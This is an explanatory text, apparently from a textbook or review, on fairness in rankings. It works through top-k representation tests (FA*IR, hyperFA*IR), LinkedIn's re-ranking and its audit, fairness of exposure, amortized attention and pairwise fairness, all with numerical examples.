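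Suppose p is 0.5 and α is 0.1. The chance of no women in the top three is 12.5%, which is acceptable because it is above α. For the top four it is 6.25%, so the top four must include at least one woman. The chance of at most one woman is 10.9% in the top six and 6.25% in the top seven, so the second woman must appear by seventh place. For ranks 1 to 10, the minimums are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

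Testing every k gives a fair list many chances to fail. With the minimums above, a list made by tossing a fair coin fails somewhere in its first ten places 12.9% of the time instead of 10%, and longer lists fail more often. Zehlike and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of at least one failure and search for a stricter level for the individual tests that lowers this chance to α. For a top 100 with p = 0.5, this level is 0.0207, so the first woman must appear by sixth place instead of fourth. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) later improved this search.

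FA\*IR also repairs lists by filling positions from the top, taking the highest-scoring protected person whenever the minimum requires one and otherwise the highest-scoring person from either group.

### Finite pools and hyperFA\*IR

*hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which describes drawing people at random from a pool of applicants without putting them back. The chance that the next person is a woman then depends on how many women and men remain, whereas the binomial keeps it fixed. The two distributions are similar when k is small compared with the pool, but diverge once k exceeds about a tenth of it.

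The table compares the minimum number of women under each rule for a pool of five women and five men. Both statistical tests use a level of 0.1 without the correction for repeated tests.

| Top k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial (FA\*IR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hypergeometric (hyperFA\*IR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
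| Rounding rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Women in the mixed list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mixed list passes the binomial test but fails the hypergeometric one at k = 7. With two women in the first seven places, the last three must all be women, and a random order produces this only 8.3% of the time.

To correct for repeated tests, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues simulate many random orders of the same pool and record how unlikely the worst top k is in each. This pool is small enough to count exactly instead. Of the 252 ways to arrange five women and five men, 36 (14.3%) have a top k at least as unlikely as the worst one in the mixed list. This is above 10%, so the list passes with this correction.

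Cartier van Dissel and colleagues also compared the tests on students whom a university had ranked by grades. In one cohort, women were overrepresented in most of the list and all ranked in roughly the top 70%, so only men were at the bottom. According to the hypergeometric test, a random order would look this uneven only 1.68% of the time, but the binomial test detected no unfairness.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking

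LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search for candidates. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), men list more skills in which they are less proficient and often engage more aggressively with recruiters, and algorithms that learn from this behaviour can put women at a disadvantage. In 2018, LinkedIn added a separate algorithm to make search results more representative.

For each search, the system Geyik and colleagues describe found everyone who matched the recruiter's criteria, used their gender distribution as the target and scored each candidate by the likelihood of a successful hire. An algorithm called DetGreedy then filled the list from the top. If any group was about to fall below its rounded-down minimum, the next place went to the best-scored candidate from such a group. Otherwise it went to the best-scored candidate from any group still below its rounded-up maximum.

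In the earlier example of college applicants, DetGreedy with a target of 50% would produce the admissions officer's final order, with women second and fourth. Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy always meets the minimums for up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more. They also developed a more complex algorithm that works for any number of groups.

"Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search" measures results with skew, the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top k divided by its target share. A group with half its target share has a skew of −0.69 (the paper gives −0.3, the base-10 logarithm). MinSkew is the skew of the worst-represented group. In a three-week test in 2018 involving hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of them saw re-ranked results.

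| Measure | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met every minimum | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

These skews correspond to about 77% and 99% of the target share. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide.

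LinkedIn has since described a broader approach. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates equal treatment by AI models from "product equity", which other features of a product can promote. According to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), one such feature notifies recruiters when their results contain few people from some group, but the researchers never saw this notification during their evaluation.

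An independent audit collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. In nearly every search for a specific job, women held less than their share of the top 25 places, but the gap almost vanished after about 75th place. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the average MinSkew was significantly worse than −0.011 for the top 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. Women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 and top 50 on later days.

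The audit does not establish that LinkedIn's algorithm had stopped working. The auditors guessed gender from first names, could see only people within three connections of their account, and relied on LinkedIn's older publications to understand how the system works. The rounding rule also allows a small shortfall. If women are 30% of the matching candidates, seven women in the top 25 are enough, which gives a skew of −0.07. If women tend to have lower scores, the top 25 will often include only this minimum number of them.

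### Objections and replies

A representation target by itself ignores relevance, since a list that promoted the least qualified women would satisfy it. The algorithms avoid this by keeping each group in order of score, and Zehlike and colleagues prove that FA\*IR passes over better-scored people only as far as the minimums require. In one experiment, they selected the 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk from 18,000 COMPAS records. Black defendants were 51% of the records but only 25% of those selected. With a target of 50%, FA\*IR raised their share to 46%, and DCG remained at 98.6% of its maximum. Individuals can still lose a lot from the reordering, and the largest drop was 319 places.

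This may not be a real loss of relevance if the scores underrate a group, because promoting its members may then improve the list. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of Black pilots who have fewer flight hours because they have had fewer opportunities to fly. Geyik and colleagues answer the objection differently. They base the target on the candidates who match the search, and they equate this with equal opportunity. But this treats all matching candidates as equally qualified, even though the system scores them differently.

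Another difficulty is that re-ranking requires knowing each person's group. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. They show that fairness can still be measured without individual labels. LinkedIn estimates the probability of each race from a member's surname and location, and combines these estimates with the self-reports, some of which it randomly alters to protect privacy. Three people with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to a group count as 1.5 members of that group. One team holds these estimates and another holds the ranking results, and encryption lets them compute group averages without seeing each other's data. LinkedIn uses the system to test its rankings and deletes the individual estimates afterwards. A re-ranker like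 DetGreedy could not use such averages, because it needs each person's group to decide who comes next.

A third objection is that a share of the top k treats all k places alike. Checking every k largely answers this, because swapping a man and a woman within the top 10 leaves the count at k = 10 unchanged but changes it at some smaller k. But small advantages can still add up. The alternating list satisfies the rounding rule at every k, yet a man always comes just before each woman, so under the usual position weights the men receive 25% more attention in total. If men's best scores are slightly higher in every search, the rule allows a man to come first every time.

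## Dividing exposure between groups

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) proposes dividing attention between groups instead of counting places in the top k. An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from its positions in the rankings people see. If a system varies its rankings, an item ranked first in half of them and second in the other half has an exposure equal to the average of the attention weights for those two positions. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still uses this definition.

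The main example in "Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" has six applicants for a software engineering job. If an applicant has a relevance of 0.80, 80% of the employers who run the search would find that applicant relevant.

| Position | Weight | Applicant | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | man | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | man | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.50 | man | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.43 | woman | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.39 | woman | 0.76 |
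| 6 | 0.36 | woman | 0.75 |

The women's average exposure is 0.39, 45% less than the men's 0.71, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims put the difference in exposure at 30%, which fits the gap between the groups' shares of all exposure (64% for men and 36% for women).

Their argument for correcting this ranking assumes that position drives attention, that attention is what should be shared out, and that a tiny gap in relevance does not justify a large gap in attention. Critics have challenged each assumption.

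### Does position drive attention?

Ordinary click data cannot show whether position itself affects which results people examine, because the results at the top of a list are usually also the best ones. The travel site Expedia provided better evidence by showing hotels in random order for some searches. *The Power of Rankings*, which analysed this experiment, found that position affects which hotels people examine.

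Attention also depends on more than position. An eye-tracking study in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking* (2021) found that an item that stands out changes the order in which people scan a list and the attention other items get. For example, a red discount tag on a single product can attract attention wherever the product is, according to *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025). The same position can also be worth more to one item than to another. In the Expedia data, Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) found that cheaper hotels gain more clicks and bookings from moving up than expensive ones do.

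Singh and Joachims's method partly answers this objection because it accepts any position weights, including ones measured in an experiment. But each position has one fixed weight, so the method cannot represent the influence of neighbouring items. Later methods avoid the problem instead of modelling it. OMIT keeps conspicuous items out of the top of the list, and the method in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) avoids showing rankings whose distribution of exposure is unknown. The assumption therefore holds on average, but any exposure figure is an estimate.

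### Is attention the right good to share?

An employer cannot interview an applicant they never notice, so Singh and Joachims treat exposure as the scarce resource that a ranking allocates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites their argument as a reason that fairness definitions for classifiers do not fully apply to applicant screening.

However, attention may not get applicants the jobs they want. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two employers each see three workers, in positions with exposure weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One employer sees a worker from the red group followed by two from the blue group, and the other sees one blue worker followed by two red ones. Each group has a total exposure of 1. But if the second employer ignores the blue worker and looks at the red ones as if they were first and second,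 the red group's actual exposure is 1.5 and the blue group's is 0.4.

The kind of opportunity matters too. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, point out that a system could show mostly men for high-paying jobs and mostly women for low-paying ones and still satisfy fairness of exposure. For platforms that match people with each other, *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that meeting a fair exposure target is not enough to keep users.

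The best evidence that higher positions lead to better outcomes comes from an experiment. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose four of ten workers for each of three jobs. The profiles came from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. Some participants saw the site's own order and others saw a list re-ranked by DetGreedy, the algorithm that LinkedIn used. When three of the ten workers were women, re-ranking raised the share of first choices that went to women from 10% to 28% for help with moving house, from 16% to 29% for event staffing and from 21% to 28% for shopping.

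The effect on all four choices together was much smaller, at 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, and depended on the workers' profiles. For the moving job, women's share of all choices rose from 12% to 22% where their profiles resembled the men's, but only from 17% to 18% where the women had completed far fewer tasks. DetGreedy works with top-k minimums, so the experiment tests whether position affects outcomes, not whether dividing exposure equally would make them equal. In the Expedia data, position had no further effect on purchases once people had looked at a hotel, so attention seems to be necessary for success but not a good measure of it.

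### Can a small gap in relevance justify a large gap in attention?

Any ranking has to put someone first, and ordering applicants by their probability of relevance serves employers best. A defender of the original ranking could argue that the men earned their places, even if only by a small margin.

Singh and Joachims reply that a system has responsibilities to the people it ranks as well as to its users. The men lead by three percentage points but get 82% more attention, and the size of that gap reflects how people read lists, not how good the applicants are. Even the lead may be undeserved, since it would also appear if 3% of employers were biased against women. In this case, correcting the ranking would make it only slightly less useful to employers.

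This reply shows that the reward is disproportionate but doesn't establish the right proportion. Saito and Joachims object that most researchers make exposure proportional to relevance without explaining why it should not be proportional to relevance squared or something else. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, take proportionality from the idea of equity in economics and psychology, that people's rewards should match their contributions. They present this as a normative claim, not a finding. Singh and Joachims offer three rules and expect the right one to depend on the application.

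### Three constraints on exposure

Let eᵢ be the exposure of person i and uᵢ that person's relevance. Each constraint requires one quantity to be the same in every group:

- Equal exposure: the average of eᵢ.
- Exposure proportional to relevance: the average of eᵢ divided by the average of uᵢ.
- Click rate proportional to relevance: the average of uᵢeᵢ divided by the average of uᵢ. Here uᵢeᵢ is the expected click rate, because the model assumes that people click on whatever they look at and find relevant.

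For the six applicants, the constraints lead to these average exposures:

| Constraint | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Click rate proportional to relevance | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A constraint on clicks leads to almost equal exposure because the men are about 4% more relevant on average, so equal exposure already gives them about 4% more clicks. If they also got 4% more exposure, they would get about 8% more clicks.

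Equal exposure corresponds to demographic parity, since neither depends on relevance or true labels. But while two groups with the same approval rate have the same distribution of yes-or-no decisions, two groups with the same average exposure can hold very different positions. Suppose four women take places 1, 6, 7 and 8 in a list of eight, and four men take places 2 to 5. The women's average exposure is 0.50 and the men's is 0.49, yet an employer who interviews the top five will meet only one woman. The rounding rule for top-k shares would reject this list.

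None of the standard criteria corresponds exactly to making exposure proportional to relevance. For loans, it would require approval rates to be proportional to base rates. The bank in the earlier example satisfied equalized odds but not this condition, because its approval rates were 60% and 50% and the base rates were 60% and 40%. The constraint uses only group averages, so it could hold even if the women's share of exposure went mostly to the least relevant women.

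The click-rate constraint comes closest to equal opportunity. If relevance is yes or no, it requires relevant women and relevant men to have the same average exposure. A perfect ranker can achieve this by putting all the relevant people first, in a new random order for each viewer. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes judging search and recommendation systems by how they distribute exposure over many such rankings. When relevance comes in degrees, the constraint no longer resembles equal opportunity, which a perfect classifier always satisfies. If every man has a relevance of 0.9 and every woman 0.1, the constraint requires both groups to have the same average exposure, so listing people in order of true relevance violates it.

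Singh and Joachims call the two relevance-based constraints "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", but these terms have other meanings in US law. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, so a system that uses applicants' sex to adjust their exposure might be accused of it. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a neutral practice on different groups. As *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes, the law allows exceptions, such as business necessity, but the click-rate formula has no term for them.

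The choice between the constraints depends partly on whether the designer trusts the relevance scores. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification* links demographic parity to the view that groups do not really differ in the quality of interest, and equalized odds to the view that the data are accurate, but considers both views unlikely to be true in practice. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention where the scores are probably biased and nobody can confidently correct them, and also where relevance plays no role, as in a list of election candidates on an information website.

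### From a constraint to a ranking

A single ranking can rarely satisfy any of these constraints exactly, so Singh and Joachims mix several:

1. Collect each person's relevance in a list u and each position's weight in a list v.
2. Set up a table P with a row for each person and a column for each position. Each cell will contain the probability that the person gets that position, so every row and every column has to add up to 1.
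3. Find the probabilities that give the highest expected DCG, uᵀPv, among those that satisfy the constraint. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.
4. Split the table into ordinary rankings, each with its own probability. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that this is possible.
5. Draw one of these rankings at random for each viewer.

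The constraint is fᵀPv = 0. To give three men and three women equal exposure as groups, the designer sets f to 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman. To make exposure proportional to relevance, the designer divides each value by the average relevance of that person's group. To make click rates proportional to relevance, the designer also multiplies each value by the person's own relevance.

Working with the table saves much computation. Six applicants have 720 possible orders, but the table has only 36 cells. With 25 items, there are more than 10²⁵ orders but only 625 cells. Step 4 needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 rankings for n people, or 26 for six.

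For equal exposure, this table is one of the best solutions:

| Applicant | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Place 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.77 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Woman, 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

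To give men and women equal exposure, the system can alternate them in two lists, one starting with a man and the other with a woman, and give each employer an even chance of seeing either. To make exposure proportional to relevance instead, it can keep the same lists but show the one that starts with a man to 57% of employers.

Other methods build the constraint into training. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) adds half the squared difference between the groups' average exposures to the training loss as a penalty. *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues, 2021) trains a ranker against an adversary that picks the least favourable relevance values consistent with the training data. It also gives more weight to the exposure of more relevant people within each group, which preserves more of the ranking's usefulness. Its version of equal exposure therefore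 resembles the click-rate constraint.

### What the constraints cost

For the six applicants, Singh and Joachims report that equal exposure lowers DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%. Before the correction, men had 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as women. The paper prints relevance values from 0.81 to 0.76, but these figures match values from 0.82 to 0.77. The DCG figures use natural logarithms, which make every weight 1.44 times as large as with base 2 but do not affect the percentage.

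The loss is small only because the applicants are almost equally relevant. Suppose the men's values are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women's are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure ignores relevance, so the same two alternating lists are still optimal. For half the employers, the top-ranked applicant is now a woman whom only 3% of employers would find relevant. DCG falls 21%, from 2.53 to 1.99. If one group contains all the relevant items and the other keeps growing, the usefulness of the fair ranking approaches zero. Hardt and colleagues made a similar criticism of demographic parity for classifiers.

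No ranking can make exposure proportional to relevance here. The men's average relevance is 40.5 times the women's, but even with all the men on top, their average exposure is only 1.82 times as high. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group to push the women further down, but logarithmic weights shrink so slowly that the women would have to start below roughly the 10¹⁷th place. The constraint is more realistic if positions beyond some cut-off get no attention.

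Singh and Joachims also tested the constraints on 25 news articles from two sources. In the most useful ranking, the second source first appeared in fifth place, and equal exposure moved it up to first or second. Making exposure proportional to relevance changed DCG very little, because the original ranking almost satisfied that constraint. The click-rate constraint lowered DCG more than proportional exposure did, but less than equal exposure.

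### Fairness on average, but not in each list

The random draw makes exposure equal in expectation, but each employer sees only one list. In a list that starts with a man and then alternates, the men's average exposure is 33% higher than the women's. If ten employers search, there is an 11% chance that at least eight of them see the same sex first.

Singh and Joachims recommend linking the draw to the viewer's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same list. This avoids confusing people, but repeated searches by one employer then cannot even out the difference in exposure. If that employer does most of the hiring, a single draw determines which sex has the advantage.

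### Evening out attention over many rankings

Biega and colleagues track the attention each person receives across searches instead of relying on chance. They compare it with the attention that person deserved, which is proportional to relevance in each search. For every new search, an optimiser chooses the order that minimises the total gap between the two, subject to a limit on the loss of ranking quality.

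Suppose two apartment hosts, A and B, deserve 60% and 40% of the attention, and searchers look only at the first result. If quality loss is not limited, the method works as follows.

| Search | Deserved so far (A, B) | Who comes first | Received so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1.2, 0.8 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1.8, 1.2 | A | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2.4, 1.6 | B | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 3.0, 2.0 | A | 3, 2 |

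After five searches, both hosts have received exactly the exposure they deserved. However, putting B first reduces the quality of that ranking to 62% of the maximum, measured by the version of DCG that Biega and colleagues use. If the platform requires at least 80%, A comes first every time and the gap keeps growing.

Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb apartments in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. Repeating the same ranking by rating steadily increased unfairness. When all attention went to the first place and there was no quality limit, the method brought unfairness close to zero about once every n searches, where n is the number of apartments (1,728 in Geneva). Results were better when the searches used different ratings, such as cleanliness and location, because different apartments then ranked highest. *Beyond Match Maximization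 and Fairness* describes a simpler method, FairCo, which adds a bonus to the scores of people who have received too little exposure for their merit. The bonus grows as long as the shortfall lasts.

Compensation can also come too late, since an applicant gains nothing from a high position after the employer has filled the job. Patro and colleagues describe two news agencies that publish equally good articles on the same event. One is ranked first when the story breaks, and the other is ranked first an hour later. The first position has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so each agency has a total exposure of 1. But if interest has halved by the later time, the agency that was ranked first initially gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.7.

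Equal exposure totals may also hide which users saw each item. Saito and Joachims describe two items and two users who look only at the top result. Item 1 has a relevance of 0.8 to the first user and 0.5 to the second, while item 2 has a relevance of 0.3 and 0.4. If exposure must be proportional to total relevance, the policy that maximises total expected clicks always shows item 1 to the first user and shows item 2 to the second user 70% of the time. Item 2 then gets 0.28 expected clicks, fewer than the 0.35 it would get from a random order. Saito and Joachims propose choosing the policy that maximises the product of the items' expected clicks. This policy shows each item to the user for whom it is more relevant, so item 1 gets 0.8 expected clicks and item 2 gets 0.4. Both items do better than in a random order, and total expected clicks fall from 1.23 to 1.20.

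Providers can exploit rules that divide exposure by item. In another example from Patro and colleagues, two providers have two items each, all equally relevant, so each provider gets half the recommendations. If one provider adds a copy of one of its items and the copy goes undetected, each of the five items gets 20% of the recommendations, and that provider's share rises to 60%.

### Inequality within a group

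Group constraints do not limit differences in exposure between members of the same group. In the two alternating lists, the most relevant man is always first or second and has an expected exposure of 0.82, while the least relevant man is always fifth or sixth and has 0.37. The least relevant man gets less than half as much exposure for a difference in relevance of 0.02, and the same is true among the women. This kind of disproportion motivated the correction, and the linear program preserves it because putting the most relevant members of each group first raises DCG.

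Singh and Joachims acknowledge the problem and suggest adding constraints for other attributes, such as race or disability. In the extreme case where each person is a separate group, making exposure proportional to relevance comes close to the aim of Biega and colleagues, who point out that if every individual receives attention in proportion to relevance, every group does too. The click-rate constraint fails in this case. A single person's click rate divided by their relevance is their exposure, so everyone would need the same exposure whatever their relevance, and no ranking that satisfies the constraint would do better than a random order.

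## Equal opportunity as pairwise accuracy

Equal opportunity compares how often the deserving members of each group receive a positive decision. A classifier makes that decision by comparing a score with a threshold. A ranking has no threshold, so whether a score amounts to a positive decision depends on the other scores in the list. Suppose a recommender system predicts a 60% chance that a user will click on an item, and the user does click. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* that 0.6 looks like an underestimate, yet the item still ranks first if every other prediction is lower. The same item ranks last if every other prediction is 0.7.

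Beutel and colleagues replace the threshold with comparisons between two items that compete for the same user's attention. Pairwise accuracy is the chance that the system ranks an item the user clicks above one the user ignores:

P(score of j > score of j′ | the user clicks j but not j′)

Pairwise fairness requires pairwise accuracy to be the same whichever group the clicked item j belongs to. Beutel and colleagues compare only clicks that lead to the same level of engagement, such as time spent reading, because a system could otherwise do well by promoting clickbait. When the pairs come from a whole population instead of a single list, statisticians call pairwise accuracy the AUC (area under the curve).

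### Pairs within and between groups

Two lists of six items, three from group A and three from group B, show why one overall figure is not enough.

| Order | Clicked item | Correct pairs, all | Correct pairs, same group | Correct pairs, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The clicked item is fourth in both lists, so overall accuracy is 2/5 in each. But only the second list puts every group B item below every group A item, even though this user wanted an item from group B.

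Beutel and colleagues therefore split the measure in two. Within-group accuracy measures how well the system orders pairs of items from the same group. Between-group accuracy does the same for pairs from different groups, which shows whether the system's mistakes push a whole group down the ranking. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, so a good result within groups can hide a bad one between them. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes pairwise fairness in between-group terms, as not systematically placing disadvantaged people below less qualified people from the favoured group.

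### Why equalized odds disappears as a separate condition

*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to any number of groups and to graded relevance. For each combination of groups, it measures accuracy on pairs where the more relevant item is from the first group and the less relevant item is from the second. Pairwise equal opportunity requires all these accuracies to be equal. The paper's example is a system that ranks restaurants for students who prefer cheap ones.

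| Cheap restaurant | Above an expensive French one | Above an expensive Mexican one | Above an expensive Chinese one | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mexican | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The system violates the condition. For example, it ranks a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one 68% of the time, but a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one only 61% of the time. With many groups, some combinations have too few pairs to measure, so Narasimhan and colleagues also define a looser condition that compares only the averages in the last column. Mexican and Chinese restaurants meet this condition when compared with each other, but French restaurants have a ten-point advantage.

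For yes-or-no decisions, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. This distinction disappears with pairs. For each pair of a French and a Mexican restaurant, we can ask whether the French one is cheaper. The 68% is then the system's true positive rate, and the 61% is its true negative rate. If we ask instead whether the Mexican one is cheaper, the two rates are swapped. Since the choice of question is arbitrary, a rule that makes all the accuracies equal covers both kinds of error.

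Demographic parity also has a pairwise version. If someone draws one item at random from each of two groups, each item must have the same chance of ranking higher, regardless of relevance. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) uses this condition to correct rankings that can contain ties. The condition is weaker than requiring that each group get a fair share of every top k. In the order M M F F F F M M, a woman ranks above a man in exactly half of the 16 mixed pairs, but men take the top two places.

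Narasimhan and colleagues observe that raters often judge items in their own field more reliably, so comparisons between a sports video and a cooking video may be too noisy to use. An auditor can then use only pairs from the same group and require equal accuracy across groups. The auditor also doesn't need to divide an attribute such as age into bands, and can instead compare accuracy on pairs in which the older person is more relevant with accuracy on pairs in which the younger person is.

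### Calibrated scores can be unfair in pairs

Calibration within groups does not guarantee pairwise fairness. Suppose users click on 60% of the items in group A and 40% of those in group B, and the system scores every item at its group's average click rate. The scores are calibrated, since 60% of the items scored 0.6 get a click and 40% of those scored 0.4 do. But every item in group A ranks above every item in group B, so between-group accuracy is 1 when the clicked item is from group A and 0 when it is from group B. Beutel and colleagues prove this with the same construction, and use a variant to show that equal average squared error does not guarantee pairwise fairness either. In the example above, that error is 0.24 in both groups.

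The proof does not make calibration and pairwise fairness incompatible, because a perfect ranker satisfies both. However, the problem also occurs with scores that people might actually use. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a standard model on the COMPAS data to rank defendants from safest to most dangerous. The model was well calibrated for Black and for white defendants. Within-group accuracy was 0.74 for Black and 0.70 for white defendants, which suggests a slight advantage for Black defendants. Between groups, the result was very different:

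- The model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did 60% of the time.
- It ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who did 81% of the time.

The standard errors are about two points, so chance does not explain the gap. The finding is relevant to the original COMPAS dispute because the tool's developer had cited similar within-group accuracy as evidence that the tool was fair.

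Kallus and Zhou nearly closed the gap by rescaling Black defendants' scores. Both accuracies became about 72%, and overall accuracy fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But rescaling one group's scores changes what a given score means for that group, which worsens calibration. Kallus and Zhou doubt that such adjustments are appropriate for risk scores and recommend their measure mainly for diagnosis.

### Google's experiment

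Beutel and colleagues at Google tested pairwise fairness in a large production recommender system. The system retrieves candidates for each user, then ranks them by predicted clicks and engagement. The sensitive subgroup they studied made up about 0.2% of all items.

Position bias would have distorted ordinary click records, so for a small share of requests the researchers showed two randomly chosen candidates in positions two and three, in random order. They recorded the pair whenever the user clicked one of the two. They used half of these pairs for training and half for evaluation.

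The training method adds a penalty to the ranker's usual loss. The penalty is based on the correlation, across pairs, between the clicked item's group and the amount by which the ranker scores that item above the other one. A strong correlation means the ranker recognises users' choices better for one group than for the other. The researchers applied the penalty to between-group pairs, where the problem was worst. They could not re-rank the finished lists because they knew the group of only a small share of items, but the penalty needs group labels only in training.

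The table shows how much higher pairwise accuracy was for other items than for the subgroup.

| Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

These percentages are relative differences, not percentage points. If accuracy for the subgroup had been 60% before the change, accuracy for other items would have been 81%. Google did not publish the actual levels. The within-group gap matters less than it seems, because the subgroup's items are hard to tell apart. Once the researchers removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference.

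The gap between groups closed partly because accuracy fell for the other items. Still, users' overall engagement did not change in most live tests. That is reassuring for Google but weak evidence that fairness requires no trade-off, since changes to 0.2% of items can hardly affect an overall average.

Before the correction, the share of mixed pairs in which the ranker put the subgroup's item first was about the same as the share in which users clicked on it. Afterwards, the ranker put that item first considerably more often than the click rate alone would suggest. Users who wanted these items became more likely to find them, but some users who did not want them saw them too. Beutel and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable and hope that more accurate models will reduce it.

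### Limiting the gap directly

The correlation penalty has no setting for how large a gap is acceptable. Narasimhan and colleagues instead maximise overall pairwise accuracy subject to an explicit limit on the gap, here one percentage point on the training data. Since each pair is a yes-or-no question, they could reuse algorithms for fair classification. The result is a random mixture of models, as with the exponentiated gradient method for several classes. They compared this method with the penalty on several ranking tasks. Each cell in the table gives overall accuracy on new data, followed by the remaining gap.

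| Task | No correction | Correlation penalty | Explicit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding experts (women and men) | 0.53, gap 0.96 | 0.55, gap 0.09 | 0.54, gap 0.10 |
| Finding toxic comments (with and without the word "gay") | 0.97, gap 0.10 | 0.95, gap 0.01 | 0.96, gap 0.01 |
| Matching businesses to searches (chains and others) | 0.70, gap 0.06 | 0.69, gap 0.05 | 0.68, gap 0.00 |
| Finding high-crime communities (share of Black residents) | 0.93, gap 0.18 | 0.91, gap 0.10 | 0.81, gap 0.04 |

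Neither method is always better. On the crime data, the explicit limit left less than half the gap that the penalty did, but lowered accuracy by 12 points instead of two. In the search for experts, the uncorrected model treated being a woman as a strong sign of expertise and often ranked women above men regardless of who was the expert. Both methods removed most of the resulting gap, and accuracy rose slightly because the model no longer relied on a misleading signal.

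The training data must label each item's group, and these labels can be wrong. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) addresses this case. It requires every within-group and between-group accuracy to stay close to the overall accuracy.

### Every pair counts the same

Pairwise accuracy gives a mistake at the bottom of a list the same weight as one at the top. Suppose every search returns one relevant applicant and nine irrelevant applicants of the opposite sex. A relevant man always ranks fifth, while a relevant woman ranks first half the time and ninth the other half. The man is above five of his nine competitors, and the woman is above either nine or one, which also averages five. Between-group accuracy is therefore 56% for both sexes, but under the usual position weights, relevant women have an average exposure of 0.65 and relevant men 0.39.

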